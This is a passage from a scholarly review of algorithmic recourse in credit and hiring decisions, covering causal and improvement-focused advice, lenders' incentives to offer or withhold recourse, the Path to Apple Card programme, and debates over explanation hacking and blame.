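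| Setting | Method | Improved | Accepted by present model | Accepted by refitted model | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features are causes | Counterfactual | 41% | 100% | 60% | 3.08 |
| | Improvement-focused | 95% | 100% | 99% | 4.08 |
| One feature is an effect | Counterfactual | 17% | 98% | 67% | 2.28 |
| | Improvement-focused | 96% | 98% | 98% | 3.32 |
| Programming skill | Counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.34 |
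| | Improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |
| Covid | Counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.60 |
| | Improvement-focused | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1.97 |

In the programming setting, ordinary counterfactuals told every applicant to improve their GitHub profile, and none became a better programmer. When all features were causes of the outcome, gaming was impossible, but only 41% of the people who followed ordinary counterfactuals had a good outcome. Fokkema and colleagues' argument predicts roughly this result for people who stop at the decision boundary. Improvement-focused recourse took people well past the boundary, and it did so based on their chance of a good outcome, unlike the methods that Fokkema and colleagues criticise. A designer could prevent any rise in errors by setting a high enough target for that chance, which would be at least 90% for applicants who start at 10%.

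Improvement-focused advice is harder for applicants to follow. In the programming setting, its measured cost was more than eight times that of ordinary counterfactuals and about a hundred times that of causal recourse. The size of the gap depends on the researchers' choice of cost function, which assigns 5 to one more step of education or experience and 0.1 to a thousand more code uploads. But the direction is believable, since earning a degree is harder than uploading more code. An applicant who is already a good programmer would do better with the easier advice, because she only needs the employer to notice her skill.

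Improvement-focused recourse also made acceptance less certain in the Covid setting. Ordinary counterfactuals got everyone accepted, even by refitted models. The improvement-focused version that averages over similar people had a target of 75% but got only 61% accepted. It fell short because the average included people whom the model would have accepted anyway, and they had better chances than those it rejected. A visitor who cares only about getting in should prefer the cough drops. But if the hospital retrains its model on people who have taken them, she will probably need the vaccination.

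The method's main weakness is the causal knowledge it requires. Designers rarely have a complete set of causal equations. The less demanding version still needs a correct diagram of causes and assumes that no hidden factor affects several variables, which is hard to test. In all these experiments, the method was given the correct causal knowledge. A lender that wrongly believed that opening a savings account makes people repay would recommend opening one and cause the defaults that the method is meant to prevent.

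This kind of advice also hides bad rules. A name has no effect on ability, so the job-seeker would never learn from the method that theirs counted against them, and might be advised to get another qualification instead. König and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest giving people who want to contest a decision a separate explanation of what the model relied on, such as their country of origin.

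### Adjusting the model to its own advice

König and colleagues mostly change the advice, whereas Avasarala and colleagues change the model to account for how people will respond. In their framework, a lender uses a linear score, and each person takes the action with the largest gain in score minus cost. A causal model, again assumed to be known, determines how the action changes her features and her real outcome. The lender looks for a "stable" model, one that would not change if retrained on people who had responded to it.

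The recommended action is still chosen to raise the score rather than to improve the outcome. Only retraining the model can reduce gaming, by lowering the weight of features that people can change without improving. With a linear score and the chosen cost function, the best action doesn't depend on a person's data, so everyone gets the same recommendation, including people with excellent scores.

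Avasarala and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if people's responses are weak enough. They tested this on partly artificial loan data with seven features and on records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. With the Taiwanese data, full retraining settled quickly, but with the loan data it did not settle at the three strongest levels of response. A slower procedure that adjusts the model in small steps made steady progress on both. The proof covered only responses many millions of times weaker than those for which retraining worked in practice, so a real lender can take little reassurance from it.

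The stable models also predicted outcomes better than a model that didn't account for people's responses, and their advantage grew as the responses became stronger. This is evidence that lenders should plan for the effects of their own advice. But it doesn't establish the paper's claim that the approach reduces gaming, because the experiments don't measure how many people improved and how many only raised their scores.

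Avasarala and colleagues replaced the Taiwanese data's record of who defaulted with probabilities from a model fitted to the same features, so these outcomes were not real repayments either. They estimated the causal effects by regression, which can make a sign of creditworthiness look like a cause of it. In their default settings, the feature that customers could change most easily was their credit limit. The bank sets that limit, and raising it does not make a customer more able to repay.

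## When offering recourse adds a requirement

A lender that can ask applicants to improve before it approves them may ask this of some people it would have accepted outright if it could only accept or reject. Those people are harmed because they face an extra requirement.

### Path to Apple Card

Goldman Sachs, which issues Apple's credit card in the United States, runs a recourse programme called Path to Apple Card. The bank's algorithm accepts or rejects applicants within seconds, according to VentureBeat (2020), and since June 2020 the bank has invited some rejected applicants to join the programme. The programme is optional, can run for four months, and bases its suggestions on the original application, according to MacRumors' *Apple Launches 'Path to Apple Card' Program to Help Declined Applicants* (2020).

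Goldman invites an applicant only if it decides she could meet its requirements by completing personalised steps. Apple's listed steps are to make all required payments on time, reduce card and personal-loan debt to a set amount, and clear overdue balances. A bankruptcy, a repossession or a new debt in collections ends her participation. *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse* (Olckers and Walsh, 2026) quotes one applicant who had four months to pay off a closed card that had gone to collections and cut card debt from over $4,000 to under $670.

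Anyone who completes the steps gets an invitation to reapply that is valid for 14 days. After that, Goldman may judge the application by its standard criteria instead of the programme's. Even within the 14 days, a drop in income or a rise in monthly payments since the programme began can count against the applicant. In the Apple support forum thread *path to Apple Card* (2020), a user quoted a warning from Apple that completing the steps did not guarantee approval.

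Apple (2024) reported in January of that year that more than 200,000 people had been approved after enrolling and following the steps. It did not report how many had enrolled, so the success rate is unknown. There was also no comparison group, and because rejected applicants may reapply at any time, some of the 200,000 might have paid down their debts and got the card without the programme. The figure also doesn't show whether Goldman would have approved some of them the first time if there had been no programme to send them to. Goldman could investigate this by comparing its approval rates for similar applicants before and after June 2020, although the pandemic would complicate the comparison.

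The programme was still running in September 2026, when Apple's page on how Goldman evaluates applications directed invited applicants to it. Apple (2026) and Chase (2026) announced in January that Chase would take over as issuer in about 24 months, and EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Plans Card Succession as Allison Beer Prepares to Leave* reported that Chase was still preparing for this in mid-November. Goldman sets the programme's terms, so Chase may change or drop them.

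### Accept, reject or set a requirement

Olckers and Walsh ask when a decision-maker would choose to offer recourse. In their model, each applicant is either profitable or unprofitable to a lender. The applicant knows which she is, but the lender has only a score giving the probability *p* that she is profitable. The lender gains *a*ᴴ by accepting a profitable applicant and loses *a*ᴸ by accepting an unprofitable one.

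The lender can accept her, reject her, or offer recourse by setting a requirement of size *r*, such as an amount of debt to pay off. If she completes it, the lender accepts her and earns an extra δ*r*, because she has become a better customer. If she gives up, the lender rejects her. Let *q*ᴴ and *q*ᴸ be the chances that a profitable and an unprofitable applicant complete the requirement. The lender's expected payoffs are then

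accept: *p* · *a*ᴴ − (1 − *p*) · *a*ᴸ

reject: 0

offer recourse: *p* · *q*ᴴ · (*a*ᴴ + δ*r*) + (1 − *p*) · *q*ᴸ · (δ*r* − *a*ᴸ)

Without recourse, the lender accepts anyone for whom the first line is at least zero, meaning anyone whose *p* is at least *a*ᴸ/(*a*ᴴ + *a*ᴸ). At this cutoff, accepting and rejecting are both worth zero to the lender. Offering recourse is worth more than zero, partly because everyone who completes the requirement becomes more valuable. Olckers and Walsh also assume that profitable applicants find the requirement no harder to complete than unprofitable ones do, so those who complete it are, on average, at least as likely to be profitable as the group that received the offer.

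Since recourse is strictly the lender's best option at the old cutoff, it is also the best option for scores slightly above and below it. Applicants just below the cutoff gain, because the lender would otherwise have rejected them and they can always decline the offer. Those just above it lose, because the lender would have accepted them without requiring them to do anything.

Further from the cutoff, the lender usually accepts or rejects applicants without setting a requirement. It still rejects very low scorers unless a requirement could either make even an unprofitable customer worth having or deter all unprofitable applicants. It still accepts the highest scorers outright if, under a requirement, it would lose at least as much from profitable applicants giving up as it would gain from the others improving. Otherwise, everyone it doesn't reject has to meet a requirement.

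### What an applicant near the top loses

Olckers and Walsh illustrate the model with invented numbers. The lender gains 1 from a profitable applicant and loses 1.5 on an unprofitable one, so the old cutoff is 1.5/2.5 = 0.60. Acceptance is worth 5 to every applicant. Each unit of the requirement costs a profitable applicant 1 and an unprofitable one 1.2. Each applicant offered recourse also faces a random extra cost, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, which she learns before deciding whether to go ahead. The requirement can be at most 2.8, and δ is 0.15. With these numbers, the lender rejects applicants below 0.362, offers recourse to those from 0.362 up to 0.661, and accepts everyone at or above 0.661.

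If the lender offers no recourse, it accepts a profitable applicant who scores just under 0.661, and she gains a benefit of 5 at no cost. If it offers recourse, she must first meet a requirement that costs her about 2.18, which leaves 5 − 2.18 = 2.82 before the random cost. She goes ahead only if the random cost is below 2.82, which has a probability of 2.82/10, or about 0.28. When she does go ahead, the random cost averages half of 2.82, so she keeps about 1.41 on average. Her expected benefit therefore falls from 5 to 0.28 × 1.41, or about 0.40.

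The next table applies the same formulas to 1,000 applicants at each of two scores, one on either side of the old cutoff.

| Result per 1,000 applicants | Score 0.50, no recourse | Score 0.50, recourse | Score 0.65, no recourse | Score 0.65, recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable applicants accepted | 0 | 110 | 650 | 177 |
| Unprofitable applicants accepted | 0 | 82 | 350 | 79 |
| Lender's payoff | 0 | 68 | 125 | 146 |
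| Applicants' total benefit | 0 | 188 | 5,000 | 332 |

At a score of 0.65, the lender earns slightly more by accepting about a quarter as many people, and 473 profitable applicants who would otherwise have been accepted don't get a loan. At 0.50, the lender accepts 192 people who would otherwise have been rejected. The range of scores where applicants gain is about four times as wide as the range where they lose, but each loss is much larger than each gain. If applicants were spread evenly over all scores, their total losses would be about six times their total gains.

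The lender sets tougher terms for applicants with lower scores, and anyone scoring between 0.362 and about 0.586 faces the maximum of 2.8. More of these lower-scoring applicants are unprofitable, so the lender has more to gain by deterring them.

### Why better recourse can bring stricter terms

If the requirement does more to make applicants good customers, some applicants gain and others lose. Suppose δ in the example rises from 0.15 to 0.18. The lender then offers recourse to applicants between about 0.331 and 0.671. Applicants at 0.34 get a new route to acceptance, but applicants at 0.665, whom the lender previously accepted outright, now have to meet a requirement.

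The terms also change for people who were already getting offers, and the direction depends on their score. Raising the requirement makes both profitable and unprofitable applicants more likely to give up. At a score of 0.65, most applicants are profitable, so the lender loses more by deterring profitable applicants than it saves by deterring unprofitable ones. It still sets a high requirement because it values the improvement, and it raises the requirement when improvement becomes more valuable. At 0.60, the lender uses the requirement mainly to deter unprofitable applicants. When each completed requirement becomes more valuable, the lender wants more people to finish, so it lowers the requirement. Olckers and Walsh calculate that the effect changes direction at a score of about 0.643.

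In this example, the increase in strictness is tiny. With δ at 0.18, the requirement at 0.65 rises from 2.27 to 2.28, while at 0.60 it falls from 2.69 to 2.62. The larger harm from more productive recourse is that more people lose outright acceptance.

### Which assumptions produce the harm

Much of the loss near the top comes from the random cost rather than the requirement. That cost averages 5, the same as the value of acceptance, so a profitable applicant would have an expected benefit of only 1.25 even if the requirement were zero. Receiving any offer therefore accounts for 3.75 of her loss, and the size of the requirement accounts for only about 0.85.

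If the random cost could be no higher than 5, profitable applicants just below the top of the recourse range would face the minimum requirement of 0.5. About 90% would complete it, with an expected benefit of about 2. But the top of the range would rise to about 0.883, so many more applicants would lose outright acceptance. Changing the numbers can therefore replace a severe loss for a few people with a milder loss for many. Olckers and Walsh provide an interactive version of the example for trying different numbers. They have no data from a real lender, so they show that the harm is possible, but not how large or common it is.

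The model has only one lender, and an applicant who turns down its offer gets nothing. In a competitive market, a rival would have good reason to accept an applicant at 0.65 outright, because it could earn 0.125 on average, and she would then ignore the first lender's requirement. Olckers and Walsh leave open whether competition would remove the harm. Competition would help less in a town where every bank buys the same score and offers the same terms.

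The model also leaves out several benefits of recourse. In it, only the lender gains when an applicant becomes a better customer, but someone who pays off an expensive card saves interest even if Goldman rejects her again. It also omits the value of being told what to change, although a rejected applicant might otherwise spend months on the wrong change. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano would add the security of knowing in advance that a refusal can be reversed. These omissions make recourse look worse than it is, particularly for people below the old cutoff.

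The assumption that acceptance is worth 5 to everyone, including people who are unprofitable because they will default, also exaggerates what applicants lose. If being unprofitable means defaulting, and a default hurts three times as much as a repaid loan helps, applicants at 0.65 are on average better off without outright acceptance. The 473 profitable applicants who would have repaid are still worse off without it.

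The assumption that profitable applicants find the requirement no harder to meet than other applicants do may also be wrong. Someone caring for her mother may have repaid every loan and still be unable to cut her debts in four months. If many good borrowers are in her position, the requirement screens out people who would repay, and it is hardest on groups with little money or time to spare.

### Moving the threshold to cancel recourse

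Fokkema and colleagues reach a bleaker result in a different way. After proving that recourse tends to increase a lender's errors if the threshold stays fixed, they ask what rule a lender would choose if it knew in advance that it had to offer recourse.

Suppose a lender accepts scores of 70 and above, and every rejected applicant within ten points of the threshold will make up the difference. Before offering recourse, the lender raises the threshold to 80. Applicants who score between 70 and 80 then raise their scores to 80 and get the loan, while those below 70 are too far away to try. The lender accepts exactly the same people as before.

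Fokkema and colleagues call a set of possible rules "invariant under recourse" if, for each rule in the set, there is exactly one other rule that, once applicants have responded to it, accepts the same people as the first rule did without recourse. Linear rules have this property when everyone within a certain distance of the boundary acts and nobody else does.

Theorem 4 shows that in the defiant case, where nobody's chance of a good outcome changes, the lowest error rate a lender can achieve is the same with or without recourse. The lender achieves that rate by raising its threshold so that the same applicants get loans as before. If the threshold rises from 70 to 80 and 200 of every 1,000 applicants score in between, those 200 do extra work for a loan they would have got anyway. Nobody else gets a loan, and the lender has to run a recourse scheme that brings it no benefit.

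Theorem 5 covers the compliant case, where applicants' chances change along with their features. Let Δ be the reduction in errors when the same people are accepted but some of them have improved first. Then

lowest error rate with recourse ≤ lowest error rate without it − Δ

Suppose 60% of the 200 applicants would have repaid as they were, and 75% will repay once they reach 80. Defaults among them drop from 80 to 50, so the lender makes 30 fewer mistakes per 1,000 applicants, and Δ is three percentage points. This is the only benefit of recourse that Fokkema and colleagues find, but the lender gets it by making existing customers do more. The 30 people who avoid a default may gain a good deal, while the 120 who would have repaid anyway gain nothing from the work.

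Both theorems require the lender to predict who will respond. If only half of the people between 70 and 80 made the effort, a lender that raised the threshold to 80 would lose the other half, many of them good borrowers. A real lender would probably be more cautious, and some applicants below 70 might then get loans. Olckers and Walsh allow for people giving up, which is why recourse helps some rejected applicants in their model and none in this one. In both models, people just above the old cutoff have to work for a decision they used to get without effort.

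### Withholding recourse to prevent cheating

A lender may also decide to give less advice than it could. *To Give or Not to Give?* (Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to applicants talking to each other. People already share their details and results on sites such as GradCafe, for graduate school admissions, and LendingClub, for loans. A recommendation especially helps someone who wants to lie on an application, because it describes a profile that only just gets accepted, which is easier to fake than an excellent one.

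Suppose a lender requires £3,000 in savings, but the only successful applicant who has posted her details online had £10,000. The lender tells a rejected applicant that £3,000 would be enough. She saves the money, repays her loan and posts the target online. Ten other people then get loans by falsely claiming to have £3,000, and only three of them repay. If the lender gains 1 from each repaid loan and loses 1 on each default, it gains 1 from her and loses 4 on the others. It would have done better not to advise her.

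Chen and colleagues build this into a model in which the lender chooses which rejected applicants to advise. Each accepted or advised applicant's profile becomes public with a fixed probability. Rejected applicants then take the easiest option, whether that is following their advice, dishonestly copying a public profile or doing nothing. In Olckers and Walsh's model, applicants' profiles are not shared, and the lender withholds recourse because some offers would lose money.

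Chen and colleagues ran simulations with records of law students, incomes and German borrowers, with a 70% chance of a profile becoming public. As the lender advised a larger share of the people it rejected, the share who actually improved generally fell and the share who cheated rose. A profit-maximising lender would therefore often withhold advice from most applicants.

Withholding recourse makes honest applicants do more than they need to. Someone who has £2,000 and can save £100 a week needs 10 weeks if she knows that £3,000 is enough. If the lender doesn't tell her, and the successful applicant with the lowest savings she can find online had £5,000, she will save for 30 weeks. Chen and colleagues call the extra 20 weeks, added up over all rejected applicants, the "social cost" of withholding. They compared white and non-white law students, men and women in the income data, and younger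 and older borrowers, and report that this cost was higher for disadvantaged groups.

Chen and colleagues propose that a government or another third party subsidise recourse, for example through free courses on managing money. A subsidy makes honest improvement easier without making cheating easier. If it halved the burden of improving, the 20 extra weeks would count as 10. They prefer subsidies to fines because fines require the lender to detect lies, and it may punish honest people by mistake. But in the simulations, smaller subsidies sometimes widened the gap in uptake between groups, because they helped mainly people who already found recourse easy. Only large subsidies reliably narrowed the gap, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether these would be worth the expense. Their proofs also take the public profiles as given, so they show that subsidies lead more applicants to improve,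 but not that a lender will advise more applicants.

The argument depends on applicants being able to lie successfully. Path to Apple Card suggests that a lender can prevent this by giving advice only about things it can check. Goldman checks debts against a credit report, so applicants can't pass by falsely claiming to have paid off a card. Applicants report their own income, and Apple's listed steps don't include earning more. This fits Chen and colleagues' suggestion that a bank would limit recourse to features it can verify, although Goldman may have thought that people can reduce a debt in four months more easily than they can get a raise. When lenders can easily check the facts, fear of cheating is a weak reason to withhold advice.

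### Compulsory recourse

If lenders offer recourse only when it is profitable, the people furthest from acceptance will usually get none. Anyone who believes everyone is owed recourse might therefore want a law requiring it. Olckers and Walsh suggest that a regulator could set a minimum for how many people get recourse, or limit how much a lender may ask of applicants, but they warn that lenders would adapt.

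Suppose the law required lenders to offer recourse to every rejected applicant but didn't limit the terms. In Olckers and Walsh's example, a lender free to ask for more than 2.8 could set a requirement of about 4.17. Meeting it would cost an unprofitable applicant 1.2 × 4.17 = 5, which is as much as acceptance is worth, so no unprofitable applicants would complete it. Only about 8% of profitable applicants would. The lender would comply with the law, but most of the people it used to reject would still have no realistic way to be accepted.

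Limiting the terms has a different drawback. With the same numbers, if the requirement could be no higher than 1 and offers remained voluntary, the lender would offer recourse only from about 0.527 to 0.646, instead of from 0.362 to 0.661. Applicants between 0.646 and 0.661 would again be accepted outright, and those still receiving offers would have easier terms. But applicants between 0.362 and 0.527 would lose their offers, because the lender could no longer ask enough of them to make lending worthwhile. To protect them too, the law would also have to require the lender to make offers, and the lender would lose money on many of them. It might respond by charging other borrowers more or leaving the market.

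Neither rule would stop a lender from raising its threshold in the way Fokkema and colleagues describe. A mandate could even introduce the problem, because a lender that had only accepted or rejected people would have to set up a recourse scheme, which it could then also use on applicants it would otherwise have accepted. A ban on requirements for such applicants would be hard to enforce, because a regulator can't observe whom a lender would have accepted without recourse, and the lender can always say that it has raised its standards.

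A duty to tell rejected applicants which changes would have led to acceptance is easier to defend than a duty to make conditional offers, because it costs the lender little when the lender can verify the changes. The duty still gives the lender a reason to move its threshold, so a regulator would need approval rates by score from before and after the duty took effect. The regulator would also need to know how many people received recommendations, how many carried them out, and how many of those were accepted and later defaulted. Goldman could already calculate most of these figures for Path to Apple Card, and they would make the 200,000 approvals that Apple announced much more informative.

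## Whether recourse shifts responsibility onto the rejected

A law could require lenders to tell rejected applicants, truthfully, which changes would have got them accepted. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, argue that advice limited to feasible changes has ethical downsides, and that explanations should aim at understanding instead. Suppose a bank refuses a loan to a 65-year-old it would have approved if she had been either younger or less in debt. Her age was the main reason, but she can't change it. If the bank mentions only her debt, which she can reduce, she won't learn the main reason.

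The harm at issue is that the applicant, and others who hear about the refusal, may blame her for it when it resulted largely from the bank's rule. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare recourse with explanations that aim at understanding, so recourse could fall short of their standard and still be better than telling her nothing.

### A reason and a route

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the bank gives applicants one penalty point for each year of age over 35 and two for each £1,000 of debt, and rejects anyone with more than 40 points. The applicant has 46 points, 30 for her age and 16 for debts of £8,000. If she paid off £3,000 today, she would have 40 points and get the loan, although her age accounts for almost two-thirds of the original 46.

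Karimi and colleagues distinguished why a bank rejected someone from what that person can do about it. Beretta illustrates both questions with Mario, a 38-year-old homeowner who wants a loan to renovate his house. The bank might tell him that an extra $10,000 of income would have been enough. Beretta uses this to explain why he was rejected, but it could equally serve as advice. The 65-year-old, by contrast, needs a separate answer to each question.

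Sullivan and Verreault-Julien had already argued that recourse is a recommendation, which helps someone choose among the things she could do, rather than an explanation, which fills a gap in her knowledge. They mention tests on a simplified model of criminal risk in which race was often among the features that would have reversed a person's classification. Advice limited to features a person can act on would have left race out.

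Separating advice from explanation answers part of the later criticism. A bank that offers "pay off £3,000" only as advice isn't claiming anything about why it refused the loan. But if its letter contains nothing else, most readers will assume the advice gives the reason for the refusal. Whether a recommendation misleads people therefore depends a good deal on what the lender sends with it.

### Blame for the refusal

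Huang and Grote, in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, credit Sullivan and Kasirzadeh with the point that when a decision is morally wrong, recourse misleadingly assumes that it is up to the applicant to improve the outcome. Suppose a landlord's faulty wiring starts a fire in a flat whose tenant has no extinguisher. An extinguisher might well have saved the flat, and the tenant should probably buy one. But if the landlord explains the fire by pointing to the missing extinguisher, he draws attention away from his wiring. A bank that tells the 65-year-old only about her debt likewise draws attention away from its decision to count her age against her.

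The argument needs three premises:

1. Recourse mentions only things that the applicant can change.
2. Important causes of the refusal often lie elsewhere.
3. When people hear what someone could have done to avoid an outcome, they tend to hold her responsible for it.

The premise about what recourse mentions is true by definition, but how far the causes of a rejection lie elsewhere varies between applicants. If a man has defaulted on several loans, a lender that points to his record isn't deflecting responsibility. The premise that the causes lie elsewhere is most convincing for people whom the model rejects by mistake. Barrainkua and colleagues call it a "misallocation of responsibility" when these people have to make changes because of the system's error.

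Even then, someone can be given a task without being blamed. A customer who has to post a faulty kettle back to the shop is doing work because of the manufacturer's mistake, and nobody concludes that she broke the kettle. The argument also assumes that people will read advice as a judgment on the applicant, which is the least certain of its three premises.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, raise a similar worry about post-hoc explanations, which a system gives after making a decision, whether as reasons or as counterfactuals. They argue that when a system explains its decisions, the people it judges appear to have some control over it. Others may then hold them partly responsible, although the control is mostly an illusion, and designers could exploit this to escape blame. They recommend interpretable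 systems, which they think would emphasise developers' responsibilities. If they are right, giving a reason after the decision instead of advice would not remove the danger, because "we refused you because of your debts" can make an applicant feel at fault as easily as "pay off your debts".

Lima and colleagues also think people may blame the system itself if it appears to give reasons. They cite research in which people blamed AI systems that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. If people blamed the system, the developers would still receive too little blame, but the applicant would not be blamed. The research concerns AI systems in general, so it doesn't show whether an explanation would shift blame toward the system or toward the applicant.

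The argument about deflection also depends on who gives the advice, and it applies mainly to lenders advising applicants about the lenders' own decisions. The landlord's remark about the extinguisher is evasive because he was responsible for the wiring, whereas a fire officer could say the same thing without evading anything. Similarly, a debt adviser who suggests paying off £3,000 is not excusing herself.

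### What the advice takes for granted

Another objection is that recourse hides assumptions about structural barriers, differences between people's lives, time and values. These assumptions can make advice useless, as earlier sections described, and can also shift blame onto applicants. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* warns that applicants may end up "bearing blame" for not overturning a decision when nobody gave them an option they could carry out.

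The 65-year-old could face all four problems. Employers may be unwilling to give a woman of her age extra work, which is a structural barrier. Another applicant with the same debts might have a spouse who could pay them off. She may also value something more than the loan, such as helping a grandchild through college, and the bank's advice doesn't account for that.

She also gets older while she pays off her debt. Suppose she can pay off £1,000 a year. After three years she owes £5,000, as the bank advised, but she is 68 and has three more points for her age. Her total is 43, and the bank refuses her again. At this rate she needs six years and has to pay off £6,000. If the bank had told her that age was the main reason, the explanation would have had practical value, because she could have planned for this by finding the money at once or trying another lender.

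A lender could address some of this by stating its assumptions, for instance that the £3,000 figure holds only until the applicant's next birthday. It would no longer be hiding them, but they could still be wrong, and telling an applicant that the lender assumed she could raise the money doesn't help her if she can't.

### Choosing a convenient truth

An applicant who could change ten features would have 1,023 different combinations of features to change, and she could change most of the features by various amounts. Many of these changes might reverse the decision, so a lender may have thousands of true counterfactuals to choose from. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call the search for a convenient one "explanation hacking". Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou point out that each method of explaining a model can yield a different explanation, which gives the lender even more choice.

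A bank might choose the counterfactual in which the applicant opens one of its own savings accounts, and avoid any that would reveal a mistake. According to Huang and Grote, an institution may not want people to find its errors, because it could lose their trust or face legal claims. They add that writers on recourse usually assume cooperation, in which the applicant accepts the decision as sound and trusts the advice. Such an applicant would find it hard to notice that the lender has been selective.

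The argument establishes that lenders have the opportunity, and sometimes a motive, to do this, but not that they do it. The practice would be hard to detect from individual letters, because everything in them would be true. A lender could reduce suspicion by committing in advance to a published method, such as always giving the easiest change according to a stated cost function, and an auditor could check that it had followed the method. The lender would still choose the cost function, but it could no longer choose which explanation to give each applicant.

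### Advice and self-blame

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, who defend recourse, raised a related worry in 2020. In their example, if someone recommends risky eye surgery to a would-be pilot, she may conclude that she has only herself to blame for refusing it. This is one reason they propose a warning when even the easiest route is probably too hard.

To show how serious self-blame can be, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano cite the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton on rising deaths from drug overdoses, suicide and alcohol among middle-aged white non-Hispanic Americans. They attribute part of this rise to the despair that accompanies self-blame. However, the deaths occurred in one population over many years, and Case and Deaton were not studying people who had received advice after a rejection. Their work is a reason to take despair seriously, but it is not evidence that a letter about LASIK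 surgery or £3,000 of debt causes it.

In the car-loan experiment by Tominaga and colleagues, a few participants blamed themselves when a recommendation was far beyond their present situation. *Recovery From Ostracism Distress* (2022) reports an experiment on people who had been excluded by others. Participants' mood recovered to about the level of people who had not been excluded when the researchers suggested a cause outside the participants, but those who were told the cause might be something about themselves were about as distressed as those who got no explanation.

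Any comparison is tentative because being refused by a bank differs from being excluded by other people. If the result did apply to bank refusals, telling the 65-year-old about her debts would leave her feeling no worse than telling her nothing, but she would miss the relief of learning that the bank's rule was largely responsible. The wording of the main reason could also matter, since "you are too old" attributes the refusal to her, while "our model deducts points for age" attributes it to the bank.

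Langer and Valera (2024), in *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, asked 138 people to imagine that five banks had each used AI to refuse them a home loan. One bank gave no explanation, two gave a reason (insufficient income or an insufficient bank balance), and two gave advice (raise your income by 10%, or ask for 10% less). On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the decision's fairness at about 2.1 with no explanation, 3.0 with a reason and 3.3 with advice. They also found the banks that gave advice more attractive.

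This result seems to count against the idea that advice feels like an accusation, but Langer and Valera measured fairness, not blame, and a person can think a decision fair because she blames herself for it. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh could cite the result in their favour, since a bank has a motive to add advice if it makes the same refusal seem fairer. The reasons in the experiment were also things that people can change, so the experiment did not compare advice with an unchangeable reason such as age.

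One result supports the objection about values. Participants thought that asking for a smaller loan would be easier than raising their income, yet they found the bank that suggested the smaller loan less attractive. Langer and Valera attribute this to participants imagining that they wanted the full amount for a purpose. An easier change could therefore still defeat the point of applying.

### Putting understanding first

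Sullivan and Kasirzadeh propose that explanations should aim to help applicants understand why they were rejected, whether or not they can act on the reasons. The lender would tell the 65-year-old that her age counted against her, and she might then look for a lender that doesn't consider age.

The proposal requires identifying the main reason, which is harder than it looks. One natural approach is to compare the applicant with somebody else and see which feature accounts for most of the difference in points, but the answer depends on the comparison chosen. The results below use the bank's penalty points and some invented averages.

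| The applicant compared with | Extra points for age | Extra points for debt | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant, aged 45 and owing £6,000 | 20 | 4 | Age |
| Average accepted applicant, aged 50 and owing £1,000 | 15 | 14 | Age, barely |
| Average applicant of her own age, owing £2,000 | 0 | 12 | Debt |

A bank that wants to avoid mentioning age could compare a rejected 65-year-old with other applicants her age and truthfully report that debt was the main reason. Aiming at understanding rules out some convenient explanations, but a lender could still engage in explanation hacking by choosing a comparison that suits it. Regulators would have to set the comparison in advance, as they would the cost function for recourse.

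Huang and Grote raise a different objection, that someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know more than the main reason for it. They imagine a job applicant, Kenji, whom an employer would have hired if he had either had one more year of experience or been white. They argue that he should be able to demand a review even if race was not the main reason, because changing his race alone would have got him the job. If the employer explained only the main reason, Kenji would not have his best evidence for contesting the decision.

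Evidence of discrimination may also involve several features together. A model might reject a woman who is not white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. Ruling out discrimination on two features therefore requires checking three counterfactuals. Three features require seven, and ten require 1,023.

Understanding may also help people less than its defenders hope. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 8,860 British adults for the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK financial firms. Each participant judged whether five invented credit decisions were correct. Two were correct, one used wrong data about the applicant, and two came from poor rules. In one poor-rule case, the algorithm rejected someone with an income of £180,000 solely because of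 a debt collection account. In the other, it did not factor in an income of £280,000.

One group saw a list of all the data available to the algorithm and averages for past applicants, but not how the algorithm used the data. Other groups learned which features counted and how much, and some of these groups also saw the exact rule.

| Result | All available data | Features that counted | Features, averages and exact rule |
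|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overall | 82% | 79% | 75% |
| Spotted the wrong data | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| Challenged reliance on one feature | 77% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the failure to consider income | 51% | 40% | 31% |
| Identified the most important feature | 67% | 85% | 85% |
| Felt confident about challenging decisions | 72% | 78% | 76% |

People who learned how the algorithm worked were more confident and better at naming its most important feature, but worse at recognising a bad rule. Belton and colleagues suggest that these people may have checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule instead of asking whether the rule was sensible. Telling applicants the main reason for a decision can therefore also deflect attention from the lender. If the 65-year-old learns that age counts for one point a year, she may check the arithmetic without asking whether age should count.

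The experiment did not include recourse, so it can't show that advice would have worked better. Participants were also judging invented applicants, and someone who has just been refused a loan may look harder for a fault in the rule. Still, the experiment is evidence against assuming that an accurate explanation is enough to protect people from a bad decision.

### Why not both?

A bank could tell the 65-year-old that age accounted for 30 of her 46 points, and that she would qualify today if she owed £5,000 or less. Telling her both would answer most of the objection that recourse hides the main reason. American lenders already have to state their principal reasons for refusing credit, so the realistic choice there is whether to add advice.

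Whether the explanation or the recourse should come first can depend on the applicant. Someone whose boiler has failed in January may want the £5,000 figure first and an account of the scoring later, if at all. Someone who suspects discrimination will want the reasons. It would be odd to insist that a person who urgently needs the money understand the decision before she is told what to change. An explanation alone may also leave her with no option but to complain or go elsewhere.

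The remaining objection is to treating recourse as a sufficient explanation or as a substitute for fixing the rule. It does not follow that advice is bad for applicants, because much of the harm comes from what the lender leaves out.

### Letting applicants ask the questions

Huang and Grote would let applicants choose the counterfactuals themselves by querying the model a limited number of times. The 65-year-old might ask what would have happened if she had been 45, or if she had owed half as much. Kenji could ask about his race without waiting for the employer to raise it. This is the most direct remedy for explanation hacking, because the lender could no longer select a convenient counterfactual.

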